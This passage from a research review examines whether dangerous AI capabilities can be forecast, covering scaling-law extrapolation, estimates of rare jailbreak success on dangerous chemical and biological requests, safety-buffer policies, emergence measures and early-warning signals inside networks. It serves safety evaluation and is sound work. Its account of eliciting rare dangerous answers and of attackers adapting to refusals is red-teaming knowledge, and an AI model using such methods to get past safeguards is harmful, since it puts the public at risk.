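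Some of the 61% of tasks that fail the straight-line test may still be possible to forecast. S-shaped curves fail the test, and Ruan and colleagues predicted several of them. But a developer facing a new dangerous ability doesn't know in advance which kind of curve it will follow. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks ability across changes in model size and design, provided the training data stay the same. A developer that improves its data between generations can't rely on that relationship.

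To forecast a model's score on a multiple-choice test, a developer has to forecast the probabilities it will give the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with the rest spread over text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The probability of the right answer has doubled, as a scaling law might predict, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

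The researchers measured the effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks. On a set of difficult science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they counted only the right option's share of the probability given to the listed options, the proportion of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. Accuracy was even less predictable, and the Brier score, a continuous metric, didn't solve the problem. These correlations are for single questions, and an average over a whole benchmark is smoother. Still, the drop is a good reason to use tasks with open answers, such as writing a working exploit, where no fixed list of wrong options can distort the score.

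AI models are not yet much help with forecasting either. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (November 2026) reports tests in which leading models tried to predict how scores would change in individual runs. Across eight sources of data, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 reliably did better than repeating the last score. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full context of a run increased its error by 27%. When scores were flat, the models tended to predict gains that did not occur, so a tripwire based on their forecasts would have raised many false alarms.

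### Behaviour too rare to show up in tests

A behaviour can also first appear after release, in a model that hasn't changed, because users run far more queries than testers do. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every million queries. Testers running 10,000 queries would have about a 1% chance of seeing one, but users running a billion would get about 1,000. A tester who sees no dangerous answers in 10,000 queries can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow about 300,000 in a billion uses. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about 3 million queries without a dangerous answer.

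Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a way to learn more from tests that produce no dangerous answers. A query that the model refuses once may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous answer on another try. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and estimate it by sampling many answers or by using the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they studied how the highest one grows as the number of queries increases.

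For example, suppose the most effective of 100 queries works once in 10^6 tries, and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same fraction with every further tenfold increase in queries, which gives about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The most effective of 100,000 queries should therefore work about once in 60 tries, even though the tester may never have seen a dangerous answer. In practice, the researchers take logarithms twice and then fit a line to the ten highest values in the test set.

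They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set-ups, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, but many of the true probabilities were so tiny that an error of that size made little practical difference. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

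The experiments extrapolated to at most about a thousand times the size of the test set, while going from 10,000 tests to a billion uses is a 100,000-fold increase. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the simulated real-world queries from the same source. Real attackers study a model's refusals and adapt, so their queries may be much more effective than anything in the test set.

Even so, this method is closer to a usable tripwire than most. The highest elicitation probability is a continuous metric, and Jones and colleagues suggest tracking it after release to estimate how much longer a model can stay in use at low risk. A developer could promise to add safeguards as soon as the forecast for the next month's queries passes a set level. This would help with behaviour the current model already shows, even if very rarely, but it would give no information about what the next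 model can do.

### What a sixfold buffer requires

Anthropic measured both its testing interval and its safety buffer in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. If a new method needs only a third of the compute to reach the same loss, and the developer also doubles the compute, effective compute grows sixfold. In 2023, Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set. Its October 2024 policy defined it by performance on relevant tasks. Under that definition, effective compute has grown K-fold when performance improves as much as it would have if the original model had been trained with K times the compute. The company called how to measure this an open research question.

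The buffer can also be converted into time, using a rough estimate in the 2024 policy. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the leading models grew 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, with about 4.2-fold coming from more compute, 2.8-fold from more efficient training and 3-fold from improvements made after training. At that rate, the fourfold testing interval lasts nearly five months and the sixfold buffer six months. In the worst case described earlier, when the warning comes at two thirds of the dangerous level, only about six weeks are left, which made the promise to pause very important.

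The buffer also depended on a forecast. To know that a model with a certain test score is at least six times short of danger in effective compute, a developer has to know what a model with six times as much could do. For abilities that models still lack, Snell and colleagues' best result reached only 4.3 times, and their method came out a year after the policy. Longer forecasts were possible for abilities that models already partly had. The company's defence that progress was fairly smooth is reasonable for those abilities, but it doesn't help with an ability on which every model so far has scored zero.

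Effective compute can't be used to predict such an ability either, because it reflects average performance over many tasks. If one dangerous skill jumps while the average rises smoothly, the next test still comes after the usual fourfold increase in effective compute.

Version 2.0 of the policy dropped the sixfold requirement because, Anthropic said, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. At each full assessment, staff instead had to forecast informally how much elicitation might improve and how well the model would do on the same tasks in the next round. The company hoped to make these forecasts good enough to rely on in judging risk. It kept the fourfold interval, but if a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to a smaller step.

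Anthropic was right to drop the sixfold buffer, since it couldn't support that number. But the buffer had given the 2023 policy a reason for testing at every fourfold increase, because that interval was smaller than the buffer. Without the buffer, the interval had no stated connection to how far away the danger was. Anthropic wrote that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future.

### Making a failed forecast the trigger

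A developer could base a tripwire on its own forecasts. Before training a model, it would publish the model's predicted score range on each of several named tests, along with the forecasting method and the amount of elicitation. If a score exceeded its range, the developer would have to take a step fixed in advance, such as testing more widely, testing more often or holding back the release until it could explain the result.

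None of the company policies described earlier works this way. The closest is the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's current policy. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach double both "the rate we'd expect" and the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the increase. This trigger compares overall progress with an expectation, but the policy gives no figure for the expected rate.

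A small experiment comes nearer to the full procedure. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained tiny two-layer networks that suddenly learn to continue a sequence they have seen earlier in the text. A signal inside each network (a later section covers this kind of evidence) appeared before the ability did. Howe set a rule in advance, predicting that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 training steps after the signal. It did so in all ten new networks with a different width and different data. It also did so in nine of ten more networks trained on a new artificial language, which is the success rate expected of a 90% range. The rule raised no false alarms in six networks that could not learn the ability.

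Howe also found that an accurate forecast can come too late to be useful. A rule based on loss predicted which networks would learn first as well as the internal signal did, but it typically gave 50 steps of notice, compared with 975 for the internal signal. A policy would therefore have to specify the lead time as well as the range. Forecasts for leading models would also be much harder to check, because a developer may train only one or two such models a year, whereas Howe could train ten fresh networks to test whether the ranges were reliable.

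A developer could also avoid setting off the trigger by making its forecasts vague. The two ways of extrapolating GPT-3's addition scores in an earlier section gave 32% and 99%. If a developer had published those as the ends of its forecast range, the actual score of 80% would have fallen inside it. The stricter requirements would then not have applied, even though the score had risen tenfold from the previous model.

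Statisticians discourage vague forecasts with a penalty called the interval score. For a 90% range, it equals the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the result misses it. A range from 32% to 99% gets a penalty of 67 points even if the result falls inside it. A range from 70% to 85% gets 15 points if it is right, but 115 if the result is 90%. Over many forecasts, a developer gets the lowest average penalty by giving its honest range. But with only a few large models to score, luck would matter as much as honesty. Someone outside the company would also have to attach serious consequences to the penalty.

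More seriously, a trigger based on failed forecasts can miss a dangerous model if its score was forecast correctly. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60% on some test, the developer predicts a score between 50% and 70%, and the model scores 65%. The forecast was correct, so the trigger doesn't activate, even though the company has a dangerous model. A failed forecast is evidence about how well the developer understands the model, but a developer can understand a danger without having done anything about it.

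The obvious fix is to add a second rule that applies before training. If the top of the forecast range reaches the dangerous level, the safeguards must be ready before the model is. In the example, the forecast of 50% to 70% would have required them in advance. So would a forecast of 10% to 95%, which is vague enough to avoid the first rule at almost any score. A developer could escape the second rule by predicting 20% to 35%, but a score of 65% would then fall outside the range and trigger the first rule. The drawback is that forecasts for abilities no model has yet are often wide, so a cautious developer who reports this uncertainty honestly would have to build safeguards for many models that turn out not to need them.

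Running many tests would also produce false alarms. If the forecast ranges are well calibrated, each score has a 5% chance of landing above its 90% range. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one such score is about 64%. Real test scores tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the figure, but the response to a single surprise should still be minor, such as repeating the test. A better prompt discovered after the forecast can also push a score out of its range, so the testers would have to repeat the measurement with the methods they originally specified.

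Even with these repairs, the trigger can't detect an ability that nobody thought to put on the list. To find such an ability, a developer still needs open-ended testing of the kind the European code requires.

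## Can complexity science's measures of emergence be applied to AI systems?

A developer can forecast only the abilities it has thought to test. Some complexity scientists have proposed formulas for measuring emergence that need no list of abilities, because they use only the states of a system's parts and how those states change. Two of these formulas are simple enough to calculate by hand for toy systems, and researchers have applied one of them to language models and to groups of AI agents. However, no score on either formula is known to indicate that a system is dangerous. The formulas suit groups of agents better than single models, but even for groups, a simpler test would make a better trigger.

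### Effective information

In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013), Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi compared detailed descriptions of small systems with summaries made by coarse-graining, which here means treating several states as one. Krakauer and colleagues also consider coarse-graining essential to emergence. A system is "causally emergent" if causes and effects are more tightly linked in the summary than in the detailed description.

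They measured the strength of those links with a quantity called effective information. A tester puts the system into each of its possible states equally often, lets it take one step, and calculates how much the starting state reveals about the next one. The unit is the bit, the amount of information needed to settle a fair coin toss. An outcome with probability p contributes p × log₂(1/p) bits to the total uncertainty. Effective information is the uncertainty about the next state when the starting state is unknown, minus the average uncertainty that remains once it is known.

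Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to one of those three at random. If it is in state 4, it stays there.

1. A tester starts the system in each state a quarter of the time. All four states are then equally likely at the next step, so the uncertainty is log₂4, or 2 bits.
2. If the tester knows that the system started in state 1, 2 or 3, three outcomes are still possible and the uncertainty is log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. If it started in state 4, there is no uncertainty. The average is three quarters of 1.58, or about 1.19 bits.
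3. The effective information is 2 − 1.19, or about 0.81 bits.

Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 are grouped into a single state, A, and state 4 is called B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If the tester starts the system in A half the time and in B half the time, there is 1 bit of uncertainty beforehand and none afterwards. This two-state summary therefore has 1 bit of effective information, 0.19 bits more than the detailed description.

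The summary does better because it leaves out the random movement among the first three states. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) shows that the gap widens as more states join the random group. With eight states in total, the detailed description has about 0.54 bits, and with a thousand it has about 0.01, while the summary always has 1 bit. A system can also be causally emergent without any randomness if many starting states lead to the same next state. Hoel's example is a network of six logic gates, which has 2.43 bits in the detailed description and 3 bits in the summary. This matters for AI because a neural network's calculations are largely deterministic.

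The answer depends heavily on how the tester groups the states. If the summary combined state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4, it would have only about 0.08 bits. Under the theory, the tester should search for the best grouping, but four states can be grouped in 15 ways, eight in 4,140 and twenty in about 52 trillion. A network of 1,000 on-off units has about 10³⁰¹ states. The survey *Emergence* (2025) points out that a tester has to choose a strategy for grouping states, or coarse-graining, beforehand.

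### Does the summary add anything?

In 2017, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the extra information "a normalization issue" in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. Starting the four-state system in each state equally often puts it in A three quarters of the time, but the calculation for the summary puts it in A only half the time. If the tester uses three quarters and one quarter for the summary too, the summary has 0.81 bits, the same as the detailed description, and the gain disappears. Aaronson argued that a complete description can never predict worse than a summary, because anyone who has it can work out the summary.

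Hoel argues that a causal analysis should treat the states at each level equally. Otherwise, the strength of the connection between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many atoms each contains. *Consilience in Causation* reports that causal emergence also appears under more than a dozen other measures of causation, and that effective information was the most conservative of those it analysed.

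*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revised the measure, and the journal version, *Quantifying emergent complexity*, appeared in January 2026. One version of the new score divides effective information by its maximum possible value, log₂ of the number of states. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* describes how the original measure depends on the number of states, which makes systems of different sizes hard to compare, and the division addresses this problem. In the four-state example, the new score rises from 0.41 for the detailed description to 1 for the summary.

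Hoel also reports that the new score can detect emergence without treating all states equally. In the four-state example, the score does still rise with Aaronson's weights, from 0.41 for the detailed description to 0.81 for the summary. But both descriptions have the same 0.81 bits of information, and the score rises only because the tester divides that number by 2 for the detailed description and by 1 for the summary. Hoel would reply that prediction and causation are different. That may be right, but a safety team mainly wants to know what a model will do, and the summary is no better at predicting that.

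### Information that only the whole carries

The other measure comes from a method called partial information decomposition, which sorts the information that several parts carry about a target. Information is redundant if more than one part carries it, unique if only one part does, and synergistic if it is available only from a combination of parts. Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and someone sets both switches at random. Seeing one switch doesn't help you guess whether the light is on, but you can work it out from both, so all the information is synergistic.

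Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, used this idea to define emergence. The tester picks a summary variable, V, whose value depends on the current state of the parts. V is emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries. Their practical test is a subtraction:

score = (information that V carries about its own next value) − (the sum of what each part carries about V's next value)

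For example, V could be the parity of ten random bits, meaning whether the number of 1s is even or odd. At each step, a computer replaces all ten with new random bits but keeps the parity the same 90% of the time. Someone who knows the current parity can predict the next one with 90% accuracy, which amounts to about 0.53 bits of information. No single bit reveals anything about the parity, and neither do any nine together, so the sum for the parts is zero and the score is 0.53.

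A positive score is enough to establish emergence in this sense, but a negative one doesn't rule it out, because the formula can subtract the same information many times. Suppose each of ten parts has a random bit of its own and a copy of one shared bit. V consists of the parity of the ten separate bits and the value of the shared bit, and both always stay the same. V then carries 2 bits about its own future. Each part carries 1 bit about V's future, because it has a copy of the shared bit, so the score is 2 − 10, or −8, even though the parity is just as emergent as before.

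Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, warn that this tends to make the test come out negative in large systems even when emergence is present. Their first correction adds back the information that all the parts share. Here it adds nine bits and gives the correct score of 1. Further corrections account for information shared by smaller groups of parts but take more computation.

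### Different scores for the same system

The formulas often disagree, even on tiny systems. In the table, the three-bit system works like the ten-bit one, except that its parity never changes. To apply the test from Rosas and colleagues to the four-state system, the tester writes each state as two bits.

| System | Gain in effective information (2013) | Gain in Hoel's revised score | Score from Rosas and colleagues |
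|---|---|---|---|
| Four states, one of which never changes | 0.19 bits | 0.59 | 0.19 bits |
| Three bits with constant parity | 0 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| The same three-bit system, described differently | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The last two rows describe the same system. The parts are the three bits in the middle row, and the first bit, the second bit and the parity in the bottom row. Those three determine the third bit, so the new description leaves nothing out. But the parity is now one of the parts, so the whole no longer has any information that a part lacks, and the score falls from 1 bit to zero.

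Rosas and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that emergence in their theory is always relative to a particular division into parts. The 2013 measure gives zero for the three-bit system because the detailed description and the summary both have exactly 1 bit. Hoel uses a similar eight-state system as an example of emergence that the original measure did not detect. If a company's tripwire had used the 2013 formula, the revision of the theory would therefore have changed some systems from "not emergent" to "emergent", although the systems themselves were the same.

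### Synergy inside language models

A language model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so a tester has to look at its internal activity, which changes with every token. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured this activity in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They gave the models six kinds of prompts, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue, and recorded the strength of each attention head's output at every token of a 100-token answer. For the DeepSeek model, they used "experts", the sub-networks that the model switches between, instead of attention heads.

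For each pair of attention heads, the researchers estimated how much synergistic and how much redundant information persisted from one token to the next. They then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, while those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. In copies of the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B saved during training, this pattern was absent at the start and appeared gradually.

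Adding random noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered scores on a maths benchmark more than adding it to random heads or redundant ones. The researchers also trained a small maths model by reinforcement learning, updating only half of its heads. Over five runs of each kind, updating the more synergistic half produced better results than updating a random half or the more redundant half. When they trained the model on worked examples instead, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

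These experiments are good evidence that the measure picks out something important in a network. But they don't provide a cut-off, because the scores are ranks. Every model has a most synergistic head, however weak the model is, and the researchers rescaled the ranks within each model to compare models of different sizes. A developer can't use these ranks to tell whether its new model has more synergy than its last one. The change during training is also gradual, so there is no obvious moment to act.

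The method also measures only pairs of attention heads, so it can't detect information that takes three heads to recover. It reduces each head's output, a long list of numbers, to one number for its overall strength. And it leaves out the layers between the attention heads, which hold a large share of the parameters.

Other researchers use the same words differently. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) sorts the heads of models that handle images and text by how much visual and language information each head carries. It calls a head "redundant" if it carries very little information, and calls the heads left over after the sorting "synergy heads". A rule requiring developers to report "synergy" would have to specify which definition applies.

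### A guessing game for ten agents

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested for emergence in groups of AI agents playing a number game. Each agent picks a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't talk or see each other's guesses, and they don't know the group's size. If they all react to "too high" in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to behave differently from one another.

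The main experiment used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, in 600 groups of ten agents. A third of the groups received only the rules. In another third, each agent also received a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. The rest received the rules, personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl applied the test from Rosas and colleagues, using the group's error as V and the agents' guesses as the parts. He then shuffled the data to break the links between agents and compared the original scores with those chance would produce.

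The test showed almost nothing in single groups. About 3.5% of them had a p-value below 0.05, less than the roughly 5% expected by chance. But when Riedl combined the p-values from all the groups, the result was a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. Weak evidence from hundreds of groups can add up to strong evidence, but a company monitoring one group of agents would have no other groups to combine it with.

The shortage of data helps explain this. Riedl's other main test looks at two agents at a time and sorts each guess into "high" or "low". There are four combinations of current guesses and four of future ones, so the tester must estimate 16 probabilities. A game ends when the group wins, and one of Riedl's checks used only the first 10 or 15 rounds, which gives fewer observations than probabilities to estimate.

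The results also show that emergence and useful coordination differ. After Riedl corrected for bias, the evidence for emergence was strongest in the groups that received only the rules (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) and weakest in those told to think about the other agents (p = 0.02). Yet only the latter groups settled into a stable pattern, in which three agents' guesses contained considerable information about the group's next error. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three kinds of group.

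Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, which Riedl interprets as agents sharing a goal while playing different roles. Neither measure predicted success by itself. Three other capable models gave similar results, while a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters mostly failed to coordinate. These results all come from one game, and Riedl notes that synergy also arises in much simpler systems, such as basic learning agents and models of contagion.

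### Why a synergy score makes a poor tripwire

Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue for these measures in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. They say AI researchers use "emergence" so loosely that nobody can compare or even properly dispute their claims. They propose that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They say this criterion doesn't depend on how researchers score performance, unlike the jumps that Wei and colleagues described.

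Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't specify what the parts are, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look or how to calculate redundancy. A full decomposition sorts information into 18 categories for three parts, 166 for four and more than 7.8 million for six, so in practice researchers study pairs or triplets, or calculate a single number for the balance between synergy and redundancy. Riedl and Rosas recommend choosing the parts and the outcome on theoretical grounds and checking whether other reasonable choices give the same answer. Riedl, for example, tried three outcomes and two ways of calculating redundancy. Riedl and Rosas also describe the theory as a framework for interpreting simpler tests rather than a required measuring tool.

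This is a good defence of the measures as scientific tools. It also partly answers the complaint that their results depend on arbitrary choices, since benchmarks involve arbitrary choices too. A regulator could require every developer to use attention heads as the parts, look one token ahead and use the same formula for redundancy. Developers could then compare their results, even if different rules would have produced different results.

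Standard rules wouldn't connect the score to harm, however. Rosas and colleagues found emergence in a computer simulation of the Game of Life in which two moving patterns collided on a grid of 225 cells. The score was 0.58 when V recorded which types of pattern were on the board. A simulated flock of ten birds also passed the test when the birds kept a moderate distance from each other, as did brain activity in a macaque reaching for something. All three would set off a tripwire triggered by any positive score.

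Dangerous systems can also score low on synergy. If a chatbot gives a novice complete instructions for making a nerve agent, all the useful information is unique to the chatbot, so none of it is synergistic. Riedl and Rosas discuss a study in which people working with an AI improved on questions the AI couldn't solve alone, and they count this improvement as synergy. A safety test needs to measure the total improvement, including any from copying the AI's answer.

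Before synergy could serve as a trigger, researchers would need to measure it the same way across many models and show that it predicts dangerous abilities better than ordinary benchmarks do. Neither Riedl nor Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues set out to do this. Such a study could be worth doing on small open models, where it would be fairly cheap. But if synergy simply rises with general ability, a developer could get the same information from benchmark scores with much less effort.

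### Are groups of agents a better use?

Groups of agents avoid several of these problems. A group may have ten members rather than billions of parameters, and it divides naturally into parts. Testers can read the messages that agents exchange, run the same group hundreds of times, and remove or replace an agent to see what changes. They can also choose an outcome related to harm, such as the number of computers a group has broken into.

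A tester still has to turn the text that real agents exchange into a few variables before calculating anything, which is another coarse-graining. Redundant groups can also be very dangerous. For example, ten agents using the same stolen password to attack ten hospitals could do a great deal of damage without synergy.

A more direct test would give a dangerous task to a group of agents and to the best single agent, with the same total computing budget for each. If the group succeeds and the single agent fails, tests of single agents understate the danger, and the developer should base its safeguards on what the group can do. This test needs no theory of emergence, and its result is much easier to connect to harm. Riedl's experiment was not designed to show whether groups outperform single agents.

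Information decomposition could still help a developer decide how to respond once a group has failed such a test. Riedl and Rosas explain that synergy is fragile because it depends on several parts at once, while redundant information survives the loss of any one part. If a group's dangerous ability depends on synergy, removing one or two agents might stop it, but if the agents are largely redundant, the developer would probably have to shut down most of them.

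## Can changes inside a network give early warning?

Measurements inside a network can change well before its test scores do. In small networks the gap has been thousands of training steps. In 2026 one researcher used such a measurement to forecast when a simple skill would appear in language models with up to a billion parameters, with a typical error of 5%. But the most accurate warnings came from people who already knew which ability to look for. Signals that don't require this knowledge have raised false alarms or changed at the same time as the ability. Almost all the evidence also comes from within single training runs, while safety policies mostly require predictions of what the next model will do.

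### Phase transitions in iron and in networks

An iron magnet loses its magnetism at about 770°C. Below that temperature the atoms line up magnetically, and above it they point in random directions. Physicists call this kind of change in a system's organisation a phase transition. The control variable is the quantity that drives the change, here temperature. The order parameter is the quantity that shows which phase the system is in, here the magnetisation, which is zero above 770°C and positive below it.

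If an ability arrived in a network this way, a developer could watch the order parameter and keep the control variable away from the critical point. But both the parameter and the variable are hard to find. Model size, training steps and the amount of data could each be the control variable. The closest to a clean demonstration used the mix of training data. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) took small language models that lacked a particular copying skill and trained them further on ordinary text mixed with repetitive passages. The skill appeared in all ten runs where the share of repetitive passages was above a critical level, and in none of the twelve below it.

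Besides the earlier objection that training adjusts every parameter individually, there are other reasons to doubt that the physics carries over. The theory of escape from one stable state to another assumes random noise that is equally strong in all directions and doesn't depend on the system's state. Training is noisy because each update uses a small random batch of data, but Dong tested this noise and other training settings, such as the learning rate, and none of them behaved like a temperature. A physicist can also heat and cool the same piece of iron as often as needed to find the critical point, but a developer trains its largest model only once.

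### Grokking

Grokking is when a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to get new ones right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied it in a one-layer transformer with a little over 200,000 parameters, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained the network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The training set was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of those right but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training set, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

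The researchers then worked out how the trained network did the sums. It represented each number as an angle on a dial with 113 positions. Adding two numbers means turning the dial by the first and then by the second. A full turn returns the dial to the start, so its final position gives the remainder. The network used five of these dials, each with a different frequency.

This explanation yielded two progress measures, which are internal quantities that change smoothly before an ability appears. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five dials contribute to the network's answers, and excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the dials' contribution is removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training examples. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose,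 because the network was coming to rely on the dials even for sums it had already memorised. Test loss dropped suddenly only after that, while weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the parameters, removed the memorised answers.

The internal measures therefore started to change about 8,000 passes before the test loss did. But nobody could have used them as an alarm during that run, because the researchers took the five frequencies from the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

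Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, tried a signal that doesn't require understanding the finished network. To compute it, you update a network on one batch of examples and then on another, go back to the start, and repeat the two updates in the opposite order. Both orders lead to the same parameters if the slope of the loss is the same everywhere nearby, but to different parameters if the slope varies, and the distance between them measures how curved the loss is.

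Xu trained networks with about 290,000 parameters on six kinds of modular arithmetic. On the four kinds that grokked, the networks generalised at roughly 1,900 to 3,400 steps, and the distance rose sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before that. The other two kinds never grokked, but the distance still grew 30- to 50-fold, so the threshold of ten times the starting level in Xu's rule for dating the rise would not have screened them out.

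*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports that the same signal came before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked on a bracket-counting task, and in 11 of 12 on a task that turns commands into actions. The largest of these networks had about 1.5 million parameters. Slower training gave proportionally longer warnings, but the fitted formula is poor at predicting when a network will grok. For the command task, the lead time is 0.149 × T^1.18, where T is the step at which the network groks. Once T passes about 39,000, the formula gives a lead time longer than T, which would put the warning before the start of training. The slowest run took about 115,000 steps.

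### Forecasting a known skill in language models

The copying skill in Dong's experiment is called induction. After reading "Ada Lovelace" once, a model with this skill predicts "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears. The skill needs at least two attention heads. One records which token came before each token, and the other uses this to find the earlier "Ada" and copy what followed.

Baherwani and colleagues found that skills like this arrive at random times in different runs. They also showed that a network can be close to having a skill before its score improves. They took the last saved copy of a model without the skill and gave up to 16 of its attention heads the attention patterns from the next saved copy, which had it. This recovered most of the performance, so the rest of the earlier network was nearly ready.

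Dong used the first of the two heads to forecast when the complete skill would arrive. Dong fitted a timing formula on five models from the public Pythia family, then applied it unchanged to six others. All six forecasts were within the 25% margin set in advance, and the median error was 5%. A version that used only one reading, at step 512 of 143,000, had a median error of 12.8%, even though none of the models had the skill yet at that step. Forecasts from 200 randomly chosen heads were off by 42.5%, no better than guessing. So even if the timing varies randomly between runs, researchers can use the first head to forecast roughly when the skill will arrive in a particular run.

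This is the best forecast of its kind, but it was an easy case in some ways. Earlier research had already identified the head to watch. Five of the six models came from a related series trained on the same text with duplicates removed. All six models developed the skill, so the test couldn't show how often the first head appears without the skill following.

The warning was also short. Dong reports that a harder skill, learning labels from examples in the prompt, appeared at about step 3,900 in a model with 410 million parameters, after roughly five times as many steps as induction. Induction therefore appeared at around step 800, less than 300 steps after the early reading. In a 90-day training run with the same proportions, a developer would have about four hours' notice.

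### The local learning coefficient

A developer worried about unknown abilities needs a signal that doesn't depend on knowing which heads to watch. The main candidate is the local learning coefficient, or λ, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. Roughly, it measures how tightly the data constrain a network's parameters. If many parameters can shift together without affecting the loss, λ is low and the network's solution is simple. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects λ to how far a network can be compressed.

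In a model with two parameters, u and v, the settings whose loss is within some small limit of the minimum form a region. If the loss is u² + v², the region is a disc, and making the limit 100 times smaller makes its area 100 times smaller. If the loss is (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the region is a long strip, and making the limit 100 times smaller makes its area only 10 times smaller. In general, the region's volume (its area, when there are two parameters) shrinks in proportion to the limit raised to the power λ, so λ is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip.

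The theory also explains why learning might happen in jumps. It describes a Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible parameter setting by how well it fits the data. After n examples, this learner favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately n × loss + λ × ln(n). Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and a refined one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 30. The learner favours the crude solution until about 19,800 examples, then switches to the refined one. This is a proper phase transition, with the number of examples as the control variable. But developers train networks with gradient descent, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but not for gradient descent. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the link to stages in real training conjectural.

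In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such stages in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They estimated λ throughout training by making small random changes to the parameters and recording how much the loss rose. They then split the run into stages wherever λ levelled off, and looked for matching changes in the network.

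| Training steps | What changed in the network |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common short phrases and began to use the position of each token |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | The first heads needed for induction developed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | The remaining induction heads developed, and the model began to learn from its context |
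| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The division didn't require choosing an ability in advance, which is an advantage over progress measures. Other training runs also produced similar stages. But λ has weaknesses as a warning. It mostly changed at the same time as the network, not earlier. With hindsight, the boundary at step 6,500 came 2,000 steps before the last induction heads began to form, but the curve didn't show what was coming. The final stage would have been a false alarm, unless something happened that the researchers missed. Hoogland and colleagues also expected only large changes to show up in λ, so a narrow but dangerous skill might not be visible.

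Researchers have since applied λ and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), Ji, Wang and Sun checked how well such measurements match what a network's parts do. By disabling and altering parts of Pythia-1B, they found that 26 of its 144 components carry out the task of closing nested brackets. They then estimated λ for every component and compared it with how much disabling that component changed the model's predictions.

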